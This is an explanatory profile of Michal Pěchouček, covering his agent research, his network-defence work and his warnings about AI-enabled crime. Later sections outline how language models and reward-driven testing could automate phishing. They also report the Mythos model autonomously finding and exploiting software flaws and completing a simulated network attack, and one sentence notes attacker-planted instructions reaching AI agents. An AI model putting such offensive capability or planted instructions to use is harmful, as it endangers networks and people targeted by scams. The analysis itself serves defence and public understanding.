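# Michal Pěchouček on AI security, cybercrime and AI governance

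## Career at the Czech Technical University, Cisco, Avast and Gen

Michal Pěchouček (born 1972) is a Czech computer scientist and, since February 2026, rector of the Czech Technical University in Prague (CTU), the country's largest technical university. He mainly researches software agents, which are programs that pursue goals on their own and react to their surroundings. He has also co-founded several companies, run a research centre for Cisco, and served as chief technology officer (CTO) of the antivirus company Avast and then of its successor, Gen Digital. In 2023 the prime minister gave him the Karel Kramář Medal for lifetime achievement in research. The Czech press turns to him on artificial intelligence because he has published on the subject and been responsible for products that hundreds of millions of people use. His background is directly relevant to cybercrime and software agents,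 but he is a well-informed commentator rather than a specialist on the labour market or the long-run course of AI.

### Research at CTU and the AI Center

The CV that CTU (2025) published before the election for rector has the fullest list of dates. Pěchouček studied technical cybernetics at CTU, took a master's degree in knowledge systems at Edinburgh in 1996, and holds a CTU doctorate in AI and biocybernetics. He joined the academic staff in 1998 and became a full professor in 2010. His visits to foreign universities each lasted four months or less and took him to Calgary, Binghamton, Edinburgh again, the University of Southern California and Berkeley.

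Sources disagree about when he founded the AI Center, the research centre at CTU's Faculty of Electrical Engineering that he led for the next quarter of a century. His CV gives 2000. The AI Center gives 2001, as does the faculty page *About group*, which adds that several colleagues and doctoral students founded it with him. In an April 2026 interview with Czech Television, reposted by CTU (2026), he said that a centre for autonomous agents began at CTU in 2000. So a group working on agents probably started in 2000 and the AI Center dates itself from 2001, though none of these accounts describes two separate steps. The centre belonged to the Department of Cybernetics until 2011 and has since been part of the Department of Computer Science, which Pěchouček headed from 2016 to 2019.

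The centre now employs more than 70 researchers on about 30 projects, in fields including game theory, robotics, automated planning, machine learning and cybersecurity. The US Department of Defense funded it for more than 15 years. Its industrial partners have included Google, Škoda Auto, Honeywell and Siemens, and it has produced five start-ups. Pěchouček had already tried there, on a small scale, much of what he now wants for the whole university: foreign funding, long projects with large firms, and companies founded by researchers.

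His publication record is solid, though sources differ on the total. The AI Center's profile page, *Michal Pěchouček*, gives more than 400 publications, while his CV gives "300+", including 36 articles in journals with an impact factor and 44 papers at top-ranked conferences. His h-index is 41 on Google Scholar, meaning that 41 of his papers have at least 41 citations each, and 19 on Web of Science, which covers fewer conferences.

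### Start-ups and Cisco

Pěchouček co-founded three companies while on the university's staff. AgentFly Technologies (2008) applied agent research to air traffic control. Cognitive Security (2009) sold software that looked for attacks in network behaviour. Cisco, the American network equipment maker, completed its purchase of the 28-person firm on 25 February 2013. Pěchouček then founded Cisco's research and development centre in Prague and directed it until 2016.

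The third company was Blindspot Solutions, which builds AI for industry. He founded it with Ondřej Vaněk and Štěpán Kopřiva in 2013, according to Adastra (2017), the consultancy that later bought into it, or in 2014, according to a later Adastra page. Adastra announced in December 2017 that it had acquired 50 percent of the company, which then had 25 employees, but Pěchouček's CV puts the acquisition in 2018. In the announcement, he said that people who wanted to work at the top of AI should not have to move to Zurich or London. He has made much the same argument about Czech universities ever since.

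He is also an investor. His CV lists a partnership in Evolution Equity Partners, an American venture capital firm, from 2017. It also lists investments in Resistant AI, a Prague company that detects financial fraud, from 2019 and in the British firm Safe Intelligence from 2022. None of these entries has an end date. He has had a financial interest in the AI security market for years, which is relevant to his warnings about AI-enabled crime but doesn't make them wrong.

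### Avast and Gen

Avast (2019) announced in July 2019 that Pěchouček would become its CTO on 1 September. According to CTU's *Michal Pěchouček to become the CTO of Avast*, he stepped down as head of the department but kept his professorship and continued to run the AI Center. Three other AI scientists moved to Avast with him, and each kept one day a week for teaching and advising doctoral students at CTU. Avast also paid for a joint laboratory on AI and cybersecurity, which Pěchouček had set up earlier that year.

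A month into the job he told Avast's blog, "My charter is to understand the future," and called AI both the biggest threat and the biggest opportunity in cybersecurity. This was three years before ChatGPT. His example of the danger was recommendation algorithms that shut people in with their own opinions and make them easier to manipulate. (Avast was itself selling data on its users' browsing at the time.)

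Avast merged with the American company NortonLifeLock in September 2022, and Pěchouček became CTO of the combined firm, Gen Digital. He left in 2024, according to his CV and his AI Center profile. The magazine E15 also wrote in July 2026 that he had left "the year before last", in an article that CTU (2026) reposted. None of these sources gives the month. Some pages, including his press profile on Qwoted, still list him at Gen.

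Pěchouček's "return" to CTU was a return to full-time academic work, since he had led the AI Center throughout. He told E15 he had gradually come to think that society becomes most resilient through work with people, and less through reliance on technology. He said that educating engineers for a world full of technology was a way to help the country. He had just spent five years in charge of security technology, but his reasoning fits a view he already held in 2019, when he told Avast's blog that people themselves have a responsibility not to fall into "the trap of convenience".

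### prg.ai, the national centre and the national strategies

Outside the university, his best-documented institutional role is in prg.ai, a non-profit association that aims to make Prague a European centre of AI. According to its page *About us*, academics from CTU, Charles University and the Czech Academy of Sciences founded it in 2019 with a significant contribution from the City of Prague. Pěchouček is a co-founder and chairs its executive committee. The association connects researchers with companies, supports start-ups and runs the prg.ai Minor, which teaches students from different disciplines the basics of AI. Its list of the people behind it includes some from Avast, Blindspot and Resistant AI, and Pěchouček has ties to much of the small Czech AI community.

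The National Artificial Intelligence Center is separate from his AI Center. It held its opening meeting on 22 April 2026. Brno University of Technology's *Elite Czech AI Club* (2026) describes a six-year project with a budget of more than half a billion crowns and a grant from the state's Technology Agency, which funded four of 19 applicants. CTU coordinates the project, which involves six academic institutions and more than 30 industrial and government partners, with prg.ai representing the non-profit sector. Most of the work is applied, producing software, prototypes and methods for hospitals, power companies and manufacturers. The consortium also wants its research to inform AI regulation and government decisions.

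Pěchouček spoke at the launch as rector of the coordinating university, his only documented part in it. He told Czech Television that every place in the world that is highly competitive in AI grew up around first-rate science, and that Czech science could support Czech industry in the same way. Jan Černocký, who coordinates the project at Brno's Faculty of Information Technology, called the centre the country's first real state support for AI. That is hard to reconcile with the OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*, which shows that the Czech government put around €50 million a year into AI research and development from 2021 to 2023.

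The Czech government adopted its first national AI strategy in May 2019 and a revised one in July 2024. The Ministry of Industry and Trade coordinates the current strategy, and an Artificial Intelligence Committee of officials and people from the field oversees its implementation. Pěchouček's CV lists even a seat on a newspaper's editorial board under public service, but it mentions no role in either strategy as author, adviser or committee member. He may still have been consulted. His documented link to national AI policy is through prg.ai, which the OECD counts among the regional networks that set up the Czech National AI Platform, a body for cooperation between the state and business, in June 2024.

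### Election and programme as rector

Pěchouček first ran for rector in 2017 and lost. He ran again after CTU's Academic Senate, the elected body that chooses the rector, dismissed Vojtěch Petráček in May 2025. CTU (2025) reported that Pěchouček won in the first round on 22 October with 28 votes, against Vice-Rector Radek Holý and Petr Páta, dean of the faculty that houses the AI Center. President Petr Pavel appointed him on 20 January 2026, and his term runs from 1 February 2026 to 31 January 2030.

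After the election he told CTU's magazine *Pražská technika* (2025) that eight years earlier he had wanted CTU to be the MIT of Central Europe, but now wanted it to join the leading European technical universities. He credited Avast and Gen with teaching him to lead organisations of many hundreds of people, manage large budgets, and make decisions he could justify openly.

When he was appointed, CTU (2026) quoted him as naming the university's three main problems: few citations, low productivity and too much "academic inbreeding", the habit of hiring its own graduates. The remedy he has pushed hardest is CTU Starting, a programme meant to offer up to ten assistant professorships a year to people who will build their own research groups. In a June 2026 interview that CTU (2026) reposted, he said he had a shortlist of about a hundred strong candidates. He told *Pražská technika* that his goal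 was to take CTU into the world's top hundred technical universities within ten years, and in June he said only that four years should show whether CTU, then 189th, was on course. The introduction to the June interview puts CTU in the top hundred within his four-year term, which is sooner than he has promised.

AI features throughout the rest of the programme. He brought in Vaněk, his co-founder at Blindspot, to head AI at the university. CTU (2026) quoted Vaněk as warning that without access to AI, the skill to use it and the money to run it, the university would stop being relevant. Pěchouček expects some research teams to produce ten times as many results with AI, or to cut projects from years to months, and expects the others to matter less and less. He is more conservative about teaching. In Czech Radio's *Matematika je pod brutálním útokem AI* (2026), he said students must still learn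 what an algorithm is, how complex it is and how much memory it needs, even though people no longer write the program by hand. He also foresaw one AI checking assignments that another had written, and called the prospect a little dystopian.

Pěchouček plans to tie CTU to industry. In June he said that a company wants its problem solved in three to six months, while a university works on questions that will matter in five to ten years. He therefore wants to persuade firms to use the university to see where a technology is heading, as he says Toyota does with CTU in machine vision, rather than make the university work faster. To help, he has created a post for industry relations, filled by someone from business, and assembled an industrial council. Its 19 members include Ondřej Vlček, who as chief executive of Avast hired him in 2019.

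Start-ups are the most ambitious part of the plan. Jakub Nešetřil, the vice-rector for entrepreneurship, said in Brejlová's *ČVUT chce být českým Stanfordem* that CTU had produced nine spin-offs in its history, six of them in the previous 12 months. The Technical University of Munich, which Pěchouček calls his great role model, generates roughly 100 to 150 start-ups a year. Its incubator has 500 employees, which would correspond to 160 at a university of CTU's size. Nešetřil hopes for about 50, and expects to wait around seven years for results, well beyond the end of Pěchouček's first term. As an early step, CTU and three partners opened Vector Space in November 2026, a hub in Prague's Dejvice district with room for up to twenty teams, as Brejlová reported in *Tažení na výchovu podnikatelů a lídrů z vysokých škol pokračuje*.

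Nešetřil wants founders to leave the university completely, with no way back. Pěchouček agrees that a part-time academic job works against a start-up, but in 2025 he proposed guaranteeing founders their old post if the company failed. His own career looks closer to this proposal than to Nešetřil's view, since he co-founded all three of his companies without giving up his place at CTU.

Hronová (2026), in *Průša, Kijonková, Vlček a další*, wrote that part of the Czech academic community fears too much business influence, and that Pěchouček was going exactly the opposite way. Mareš (2026), in *Zakladatelé místo zaměstnanců*, described the fear as long-standing. Some of Pěchouček's own statements support it. In the June interview he said that a university's success lies equally in the quality of its publications and in its usefulness to society, and he measured usefulness by money from industry.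 Pure mathematics could still do well on publications, but any department without industrial clients starts at a disadvantage on usefulness. His refusal to take on short-term jobs for companies partly answers the concern because it protects long-term research, but it doesn't protect research that no company would want to pay for.

He cannot simply impose the plan. He told E15 that a rector is not the chief executive of a private company and has to win people over. New study programmes must also go through a slow, formal accreditation process, and the senate removed his predecessor five months before electing him.

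## Research on software agents, game theory and network defence

Most of Pěchouček's research concerns multi-agent systems, in which several software agents coordinate, negotiate or compete without a single program directing them all. His teams applied these systems to relief organisations, aircraft, network security and games between opponents. The agents long predate today's language models, and their developers specified their goals and permitted moves by hand. Pěchouček is first author on only the earliest of the main papers discussed here. David Šišlák, Martin Rehák or Branislav Bošanský is listed first on the others.

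### Coordination without a central planner

Disaster relief is hard to plan centrally because the organisations involved don't fully trust one another. A charity may be willing to send trucks but not to tell an army how many it has. In *Knowledge Based Approach to OOTW Coalition Formation*, Pěchouček, Mařík and Bárta (2002) described CPlanT, a system in which a software agent represents each organisation. The researchers wanted the agents to assemble joint missions quickly while revealing as little as possible.

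Each agent divides its information into three levels. Every other agent can see its name, type and services. Only members of its alliance, a long-term agreement to share information, can see its available resources. It keeps private its preferences, such as a refusal to work under a military leader. For each task, the agents form a coalition, a temporary team preferably from a single alliance.

Alliance members each keep an "acquaintance model", a record of what the others can currently supply, and update each other when something changes. When a call for help arrives, the coordinating agent looks up the best partners and asks them directly. If its alliance can't do the job, it falls back on the older contract net protocol, in which it asks all the other agents for offers, compares them and awards the work. One round among n agents can take 2(n + 1) messages. The protocol also leaks information,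 since every agent that receives the request learns what the coordinator is planning and what it can't do alone.

The team tested CPlanT on an imaginary island with 20 agents, grouped in five different ways, and took 19 measurements for each grouping.

| Number of alliances | All messages | Messages to keep records current | Remaining messages, mostly for planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 158 | 133 | 25 |
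| 2 | 97 | 62 | 35 |
| 4 | 74 | 29 | 45 |
| 7 | 84 | 12 | 72 |
| 20 (every agent alone) | 280 | 0 | 280 |

Agents sent the fewest messages overall when divided into four alliances, but a single large alliance required the fewest after a disaster had happened, and that count may matter more. The single alliance also meant that all 20 agents could see one another's resources. The researchers found no link between the method of communication and the share of requested aid that coalitions supplied, though deliveries took longer as the number of alliances grew. They accepted reasonably good coalitions instead of searching for the best ones, and noted that the ideal number of alliances depends on future tasks that the agents can't predict. The organisations were invented, so the experiment measures how much communication was needed but gives little evidence about whether real charities would agree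 to share.

AgentFly applied decentralised coordination to aircraft. Pěchouček explained the aim to Velinger, in *Czech unmanned flights system to be tested by FAA*, as "free flight": planes would no longer book a corridor for each journey, but follow their own routes and negotiate when they were in danger of colliding. (The FAA is the US aviation regulator.)

Šišlák, Samek and Pěchouček (2008), in *Decentralized Algorithms for Collision Avoidance in Airspace*, set out how this works. Each aircraft has a spherical safety zone that others must not enter. It sends the next part of its flight plan to aircraft within radio range but holds back the rest, so that it doesn't reveal its whole mission. If two plans conflict, the agents controlling those aircraft negotiate:

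1. Each agent works out how its plan would change if it turned left or right, climbed, descended, sped up, slowed down or did nothing. It gives every version a score, which in the tests depended on the length of the route.
2. The agents exchange their options and reject any combination that would cause an earlier collision than the one they are trying to avoid.
3. They adopt the combination with the highest total score. If none is left, they try larger manoeuvres.

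Aircraft that negotiate in pairs can take needlessly long detours. In one test, 13 aircraft flew in a wall formation, side by side and one above another, and a single aircraft approached from the front. Under pairwise negotiation, the lone aircraft flew around the wall, which added 2.843 units of distance. The paper's new method lets a group of aircraft search for a joint solution and ask their neighbours to make room. With that method, the aircraft in the middle of the wall moved aside, the lone aircraft flew through the gap, and the detour fell to 0.213 units.

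The larger experiment sent between 5 and 90 simulated aircraft across a square airspace, with routes chosen to produce many conflicts in the middle. The researchers ran each method 900 times, with 85,500 aircraft in total, and every run ended with collision-free flight plans. Group negotiation added 50 to 80 percent as much distance to the flights as pairwise negotiation did. The two methods sent about the same amount of data, but group negotiation sent it in bursts that needed several times the bandwidth. With hundreds of aircraft, the search would run out of time.

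This is good evidence that the method works among aircraft that cooperate. All of them could communicate within range, followed the same rules and scored their own options honestly. An agent that scored its own detours as worse than they were could push the others into making detours instead, because the method maximises the total score. Šišlák and colleagues mention a bargaining protocol for self-interested agents, but they didn't use it in these tests.

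AgentFly later grew to simulate far more than 90 aircraft. According to the Czech Technical University, it can simulate all the flights that touch US airspace, more than 60,000 a day, along with the workload of human air traffic controllers. That makes it a tool for studying air traffic control, a more modest use than replacing controllers with negotiation between planes.

### Combining unreliable detectors

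Aircraft agents share an interest in avoiding collisions, whereas an intruder in a computer network wants to stay hidden. Anomaly detection is one way to find intruders. A program learns what normal traffic looks like and flags whatever departs from it. This can catch attacks that nobody has seen before, but it also produces false alarms by flagging harmless activity.

Even a low false alarm rate is a serious problem because attacks are rare. Suppose a network carries 1,000,000 connections, of which 100 are malicious, and a detector catches 90 percent of attacks but wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless connections. It reports 90 real attacks and about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alert in a hundred is real. If the system raises an alert only when two such detectors agree, and their errors are independent, it reports 81 real attacks and about 100 false alarms. It misses nine more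 attacks than a single detector but removes 99 percent of the false alarms.

The benefit of the second detector depends on that independence. If it also flags a tenth of the harmless connections that the first one flags, perhaps because both react to the same unusual backup, about 1,000 false alarms remain. If the two always make the same mistakes, the second detector doesn't remove any false alarms.

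Rehak, Pechoucek and colleagues (2008), in *CAMNEP*, tried to get this benefit from four existing detection methods. The system reads summaries of network traffic (addresses, ports and data volume) rather than its contents, so it also works on encrypted traffic. Each detector groups similar connections according to different features and keeps a trust score for each group. The detectors share data on which connections look suspicious and use it to update the scores. A real attack tends to fall into a single group with a low trust score in most of the detectors' models. When one detector raises a false alarm, the connections behind it tend to be scattered among the other detectors' trusted groups, whose higher scores outweigh the alarm.

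On 30 minutes of real traffic, the system did slightly better than an experienced administrator who had spent more than a day on the same data. About half of the 17 incidents it reported were false alarms, although simply averaging the detectors' suspicion scores produced twice as many. The system detected attacks consistently only when they made up at least about 1 percent of the traffic, and a careful intruder can stay well below that.

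A year later the team had five detectors and 30 ways of combining their verdicts, each of which gave the detectors different weights. Rehák, Staab and colleagues (2009), in *Runtime Monitoring and Dynamic Reconfiguration for Intrusion Detection Systems*, described how the system learns which combination to trust. It secretly mixes recorded examples into the live traffic, some of them known attacks and others harmless events that detectors often misjudge. Each combination rates everything from 0 (suspicious) to 1 (normal), without any sign of which examples are tests. Its trust score for a round is

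(average rating of harmless examples − average rating of attacks) ÷ (sum of the two standard deviations).

If harmless examples average 0.8 and attacks 0.3, with standard deviations of 0.1 each, the score is 2.5. With the same averages and standard deviations of 0.25, the score is 1, because the ratings overlap more. The system averages each combination's scores over the last five rounds, giving more weight to recent ones, and uses the combination with the highest result. It can therefore use one combination at night and switch to another during the day.

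The researchers tested this for roughly six hours on a university network with about 80,000 connections every five minutes. They checked the results against traffic from a sample of computers that they had classified by hand. The table gives the average number of computers the system misjudged in each five-minute interval.

| Method | False alarms | Missed attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of the five detectors | 12.5 | 14.7 |
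| Best single combination, chosen in hindsight | 5.7 | 13.7 |
| Combination chosen by learned trust | 3.1 | 14.0 |

Learned trust removed three quarters of the false alarms and hardly changed the number of missed attackers. It produced fewer false alarms than the best fixed combination because it could switch when conditions changed. The result is impressive, but 3.1 false alarms every five minutes is still about 37 an hour. Rehák and colleagues estimated that fewer than 20 filtering rules could remove about 80 percent of the false alarms, since most were repeats. The test was much easier than the case of 100 attacks in a million connections, because at least a tenth of the traffic was malicious.

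An administrator can steer the system by estimating the damage from different attacks. The system then tests itself more often on the steps that lead to the most damaging ones. When the researchers attacked one of their own machines, these settings let the system detect password guessing that it had previously missed. But when they applied the same settings to unrelated traffic, false alerts rose from 201 to 249 while correct ones rose only from 146 to 161. Buffer overflow attacks, which break into a program by sending it more data than it has room for, went undetected under every setting because they create too little traffic for any of the detectors to pick up.

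Cognitive Security, the company Cisco later bought, grew out of this line of work. The figures describe the university prototype, not the commercial product.

### Defence as a game

Rehák and colleagues also chose the test examples partly at random, so that an attacker couldn't predict which combination of detectors the system would use. Researchers can use game theory to calculate how much such unpredictability helps a defender.

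Suppose a defender can inspect only one of two gateways at a time. An attacker gains 4 by attacking through gateway A or 1 through gateway B, but nothing if the defender is inspecting that gateway. The game is zero-sum, so the defender loses whatever the attacker gains. The attacker can find out how often the defender inspects each gateway, but not which one the defender will inspect next.

| Defender's plan | Average gain through A | Average gain through B | Most the attacker can gain |
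|---|---|---|---|
| Always inspect A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always inspect B | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Inspect each half the time | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Inspect A 80% of the time and B 20% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The best plan is a mixed strategy, which chooses among actions at random with set probabilities. If the defender inspects A with probability p, an attack through A gains 4(1 − p) on average and an attack through B gains p. The defender does best when these gains are equal, at p = 0.8. The attacker does best by using A only 20 percent of the time, even though A is the more valuable target. Neither side can then do better by changing its plan alone, so the pair of plans is a Nash equilibrium.

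Real games are far too large to solve this way. A patrol that makes several decisions in a row has an enormous number of possible routes, and each side may see only some of the other's moves. The double-oracle method, from 2003, starts with a very small version of the game and adds moves only when useful. Adding 100 minor gateways to the example, each worth 0.5 to the attacker, illustrates the method. The full table now has 102 rows and 102 columns, or 10,404 entries.

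1. Start with one move each: the defender inspects A and the attacker attacks A. The attacker gains nothing.
2. Search the full game for each side's best reply to the other's current plan. The attacker's is to attack B, which gains 1, so add that move.
3. Solve the slightly larger game. The attacker now always chooses B. The defender's best reply is to inspect B, so add that too.
4. Solve the game again. The answer is the 80/20 plan, which holds the attacker to 0.8.
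5. Search for better replies once more. Any of the minor gateways would gain the attacker only 0.5, and the defender would only lose by inspecting one. Neither side can improve, so the method stops.

The result is an equilibrium of the full game, although the method only had to solve a table with four entries. Each player has an "oracle", a routine that searches the full game for that player's best reply. The method therefore saves effort only when finding a best reply is much easier than solving the whole game.

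*An Exact Double-Oracle Algorithm for Zero-Sum Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Information* (Bošanský, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2014) extended the method to games in which players make several moves and can't see everything, as in poker. A plan for such a game has to cover every situation a player might face, and the number of plans grows exponentially. The algorithm instead works with sequences of a player's own moves and adds new sequences as it finds best replies. It also has to keep the small game playable, because a new sequence may lead to a situation in which the other player has no permitted move yet.

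Bošanský and colleagues' algorithm mainly saves memory. They reported that it could solve much larger games than existing methods, which applied linear programming to the whole game at once. They also proved that it always finds an exact equilibrium.

How much the method saves depends on the game. According to *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021), double-oracle methods often finish while the small game is still much smaller than the original, but in the worst case they rebuild the original completely. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (2024) proved that they can be extremely slow even when a game has an equilibrium that uses only two strategies per player. In the games it constructed, an unlucky series of choices forces the method through at least 2^(k−1) rounds. The number of states grows only in proportion to k, but k = 21 means more than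 a million rounds. Practical problems seem to be easier. *Contested Route Planning* (2025) used the method to plan routes that an opponent tries to block, because games of this kind on real maps often have equilibria with relatively few strategies.

Even an exact solution depends on the accuracy of the game model. If a successful attack through gateway A is worth 8 rather than 4, the expected loss is 1.6 under the 80/20 plan, compared with about 0.89 under the correct plan. Defenders rarely know such values precisely, and attackers have no reason to reveal them.

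Leaving a move out of the model does more damage. If the attacker can also steal an employee's password and gain 3, the limit of 0.8 no longer holds, however the defender divides the inspections. This may be the most serious weakness of such models in cybersecurity, where attackers put much of their effort into finding moves the defender hasn't thought of.

In a zero-sum game, the defender's guarantee does not depend on the attacker being rational. The 80/20 plan limits any attack through the two gateways to an average gain of 0.8. However, it does not exploit an irrational attacker's mistakes. Against someone who always attacks A, the defender could inspect A every time and concede nothing. In games that aren't zero-sum, the defender's plan may depend on predicting what the attacker wants, and a wrong prediction can then lead to large losses.

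### From software agents to AI agents

In the April 2026 television interview that CTU reposted, Pěchouček said that the current enthusiasm for autonomous agents shows a strong Czech influence, because CTU had been studying them since 2000. He expects useful AI to combine large and small language models, with specialised agents working together. He thinks CTU's experience makes it ideally placed to help Czech industry use these agents.

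An AI agent in the current sense is a language model that carries out tasks for its user by operating tools, accounts or a computer. Teams of such agents face several old problems. Agents have to find out which of the others can do a job, either by keeping records up to date or by asking everyone each time, as in CPlanT. A request for help can still reveal what the user is planning. Having one agent check another's work is much less useful when both tend to make the same mistakes. This is a particular danger when they run on the same model, and Pěchouček's idea of combining different models could help.

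The guarantees developers could give for older software agents don't carry over easily to language models. An AgentFly agent had seven basic manoeuvres, a numerical score for every plan and a strict rule for choosing between plans, so its developers could show that a negotiation would end and that its result wouldn't cause an earlier collision with any known flight plan. A language model can write almost any message or program, and nobody has given it a complete list of moves or an exact measure of what its user wants. It can handle tasks that the older agents' developers never foresaw, but it is much harder to prove anything about its behaviour. It also takes instructions in ordinary language, including some that an attacker may have planted.

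Pěchouček's claim is therefore convincing about the Prague researchers' expertise, but weaker as an account of where today's AI agents came from. The researchers spent two decades on coordination problems that developers of AI agents now face, but these agents' ability to understand requests and write software comes from training large language models, which was not part of this research. The continuity is clearer in game theory. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* cites the 2014 algorithm as an efficient way to extend double-oracle methods to games with several moves, and notes that AlphaStar, an AI that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, builds on similar methods. In that branch, each strategy that researchers add to the growing game is a whole neural network.

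## AI-enabled crime and trust in digital tools

Pěchouček's research groups built systems to defend networks, but since joining Avast in 2019 he has talked mainly about defending people. He argues that AI makes attacks cheap while defence gets more expensive, that attackers can tailor their deception to each victim and test what works, and that people are easier to exploit than machines. He concludes that protection has to combine automated defence with education.

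He developed this argument over several years. In 2019 his main example of the danger was still the recommendation algorithm. During the pandemic, he told Verdict that both attackers and defenders were rapidly adopting AI, and that security firms had begun to protect people's identity and privacy as well as their devices. He gave the fullest version of the argument in CXOTalk's *AI and Cybersecurity* in March 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT.

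### The economics of deception

Pěchouček told CXOTalk that scams and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or opening harmful files) are "cognitive attacks", because they target a person's judgement. An effective attack needs data about the victim, a stolen identity and believable text. The stolen identity helps because people are more likely to open an attachment from a friend's account. Large language models supply the text, and he expected them to cause a sharp increase in such attacks.

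A hypothetical example shows why the cost matters. Suppose a criminal spends €5 worth of time researching one person and writing a convincing message. One message in 500 succeeds, and each success brings in €1,000. The average return is €2 a message, so tailored messages to ordinary people lose money. If a language model cuts the cost to 5 cents, the criminal makes an average profit of €1.95 a message. Now suppose education reduces the number of victims by 90%, to one in 5,000. The criminal still makes 15 cents a message. Education protects many people in this example, but the crime stays profitable unless the success rate falls to one in 20,000.

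Pěchouček also worried that AI would automate the way criminals test and improve phishing emails. Criminals already sent out emails, measured how well they worked and adjusted the next batch. He expected a language model to write the variants, a tracker to record who responded, and a method similar to reinforcement learning (training by reward) to steer the next round. The messages would then improve without anyone having to understand why they worked. He also expected attacks to last longer, with criminals gradually manipulating people to make them easier to deceive later.

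His evidence that people are the weak point came from Gen's data. Scams and phishing made up about 70 percent of the attacks the company saw, and malware aimed at devices and networks made up the other 30 percent. The sample is huge, because Gen could see close to half a billion devices, but its customers are mostly consumers and the figure counts attacks rather than damage. Scams are easy to send in bulk, so they would make up a large share of attacks even if people rarely fell for them. The figure is good evidence that consumers need help dealing with deception, but it doesn't show much about what most threatens a bank or a power company.

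He has said much less about deepfakes, which are synthetic images, voices or videos that imitate real people. His press profile on Qwoted, from his time at Gen, mentions his concern that deepfakes made by text-to-video systems "could warp our reality". This is a second-hand account of an interview in which the chess champion Garry Kasparov, then an ambassador for Avast, shared the concern.

### AI in Avast's and Gen's products

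Avast said it stopped 1.5 billion attacks a month, far more than human analysts could examine. Pěchouček told CXOTalk that security firms would lose if they didn't match the attackers' automation.

The first problem was that new types of malware appeared too quickly for specialists to keep building a separate detector for each type of attack and choosing by hand which features of a file it should examine. Pěchouček's teams therefore turned to deep neural networks, which learn useful features from examples, and trained them on files in JSON, a common format for structured data. JSON files vary in length and layout, which makes them hard for a neural network to process, but one general method for handling them could be used in many of the company's detectors.

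The teams also had to win over the company's malware analysts. Pěchouček compared analysts to doctors, who rely on intuition as well as knowledge and don't think they need a program to make a diagnosis. His teams built tools that explained the AI's verdicts so that analysts would accept them.

A detector trained on malicious files doesn't help against an email that asks for a bank transfer. To catch scams, Gen was studying how to use language models to recognise malicious text. Pěchouček said that simply asking ChatGPT wasn't good enough, because a firm that advises someone not to click has to be certain. His teams instead gave the model a few examples chosen to fit the user's situation and checked that its answer made sense. He didn't give error rates, so it is hard to say how well this worked.

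Homola (2026), in *Útočníci nemají na rozdíl od úředníků pracovní dobu*, reported that the European Commission's IT department wants AI to take over part of its cyber defence, mainly for speed, because attackers don't keep office hours. People are still supposed to make the decisions.

Pěchouček never thought automation would be enough. He told CXOTalk that customers could no longer realistically buy a security product and forget about it. He wanted "companion" tools that would explain what was going on in a message and reward users for paying attention. He opposed filters that hide false news because he thought they couldn't work and would weaken people's judgement. As rector, he has emphasised education even more. CTU (2026), summarising his May interview with E15's programme *FLOW*, reported his view that mathematics is the best medicine against disinformation and the pitfalls of AI.

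This part of his argument has the least support, and some of the evidence against it comes from Gen. One of his teams there built AI that told users how an app or website would affect their privacy. He said users weren't ready to act on the information, and that they either cared about privacy or didn't, with almost nothing in between. He concluded that people needed tools with finer controls. But if a warning about an app someone is using doesn't change their behaviour, a mathematics lesson years earlier seems unlikely to do much better. Education may still be worthwhile for other reasons.

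### Mythos and the limits of automated attack

In 2026 Pěchouček focused more of his warnings on attacks on software. In the May interview he said that attack is cheap while defence is increasingly expensive, and warned of sophisticated cyberattacks by undemocratic regimes such as North Korea. He also said that AI systems like Anthropic's Mythos could already find weaknesses in any network on their own. In the July E15 article that CTU reposted, he said he had long warned that AI would one day be able to carry out a cyberattack itself, and that this was now happening.

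He had predicted AI-enabled deception much more clearly than AI-enabled break-ins. In 2023 he told CXOTalk that his researchers had shown ChatGPT could generate malware, but that this added little because automated tools for writing malware had been available to criminals for 15 years. That was a reasonable view of ChatGPT at the time, but Mythos can find flaws that nobody knew about.

In June, in AutoSAP's *How a cathedral is built according to Michal Pěchouček, Rector of CTU* (2026), he said that Anthropic's Mythos could put any corporation in the world, such as Volkswagen, out of operation. He said Anthropic had developed Mythos out of concern that states or criminal groups would secretly build something as powerful, and had given it to large companies such as Microsoft and Apple so they would have a few months to prepare.

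Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) supports much of this. The company announced in April that Mythos Preview, the first version, had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. The model found nearly all of the flaws without human guidance, and in many cases worked out how to exploit them.

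Pěchouček was less accurate about why the model exists. Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as a general-purpose model whose security abilities result from its skill at programming and reasoning. The company restricted access because it was concerned about what others might do with such abilities, but that concern was not why it built the model.

He was right about who received it. Apple and Microsoft were among the 11 outside launch partners, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also had access. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more and predicted that many other AI companies would have comparable models within six to 12 months. His estimate of "a few months" for the head start was therefore fair.

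Four days before his interview appeared, Anthropic announced a public version called Fable 5, which redirected some risky requests to another model, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). The latest versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, share the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable 5.2 is available to the public with safeguards, and vetted organisations can apply for the more capable Mythos 5.2. Preventing misuse now depends on both effective safeguards and careful vetting.

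None of this shows that Mythos could shut down any corporation. The best independent evidence is the UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The institute built a simulated company network and a 32-step attack on it. It estimated that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

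The simulated company was an easy target, however, because the model started with access to the network, no one was defending that network, and setting off alarms had no consequences. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies by itself, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model failed a second simulation, built around systems that control industrial equipment. It got stuck on the ordinary office systems, so the test is little evidence of how it would handle industrial systems like those in Volkswagen's factories.

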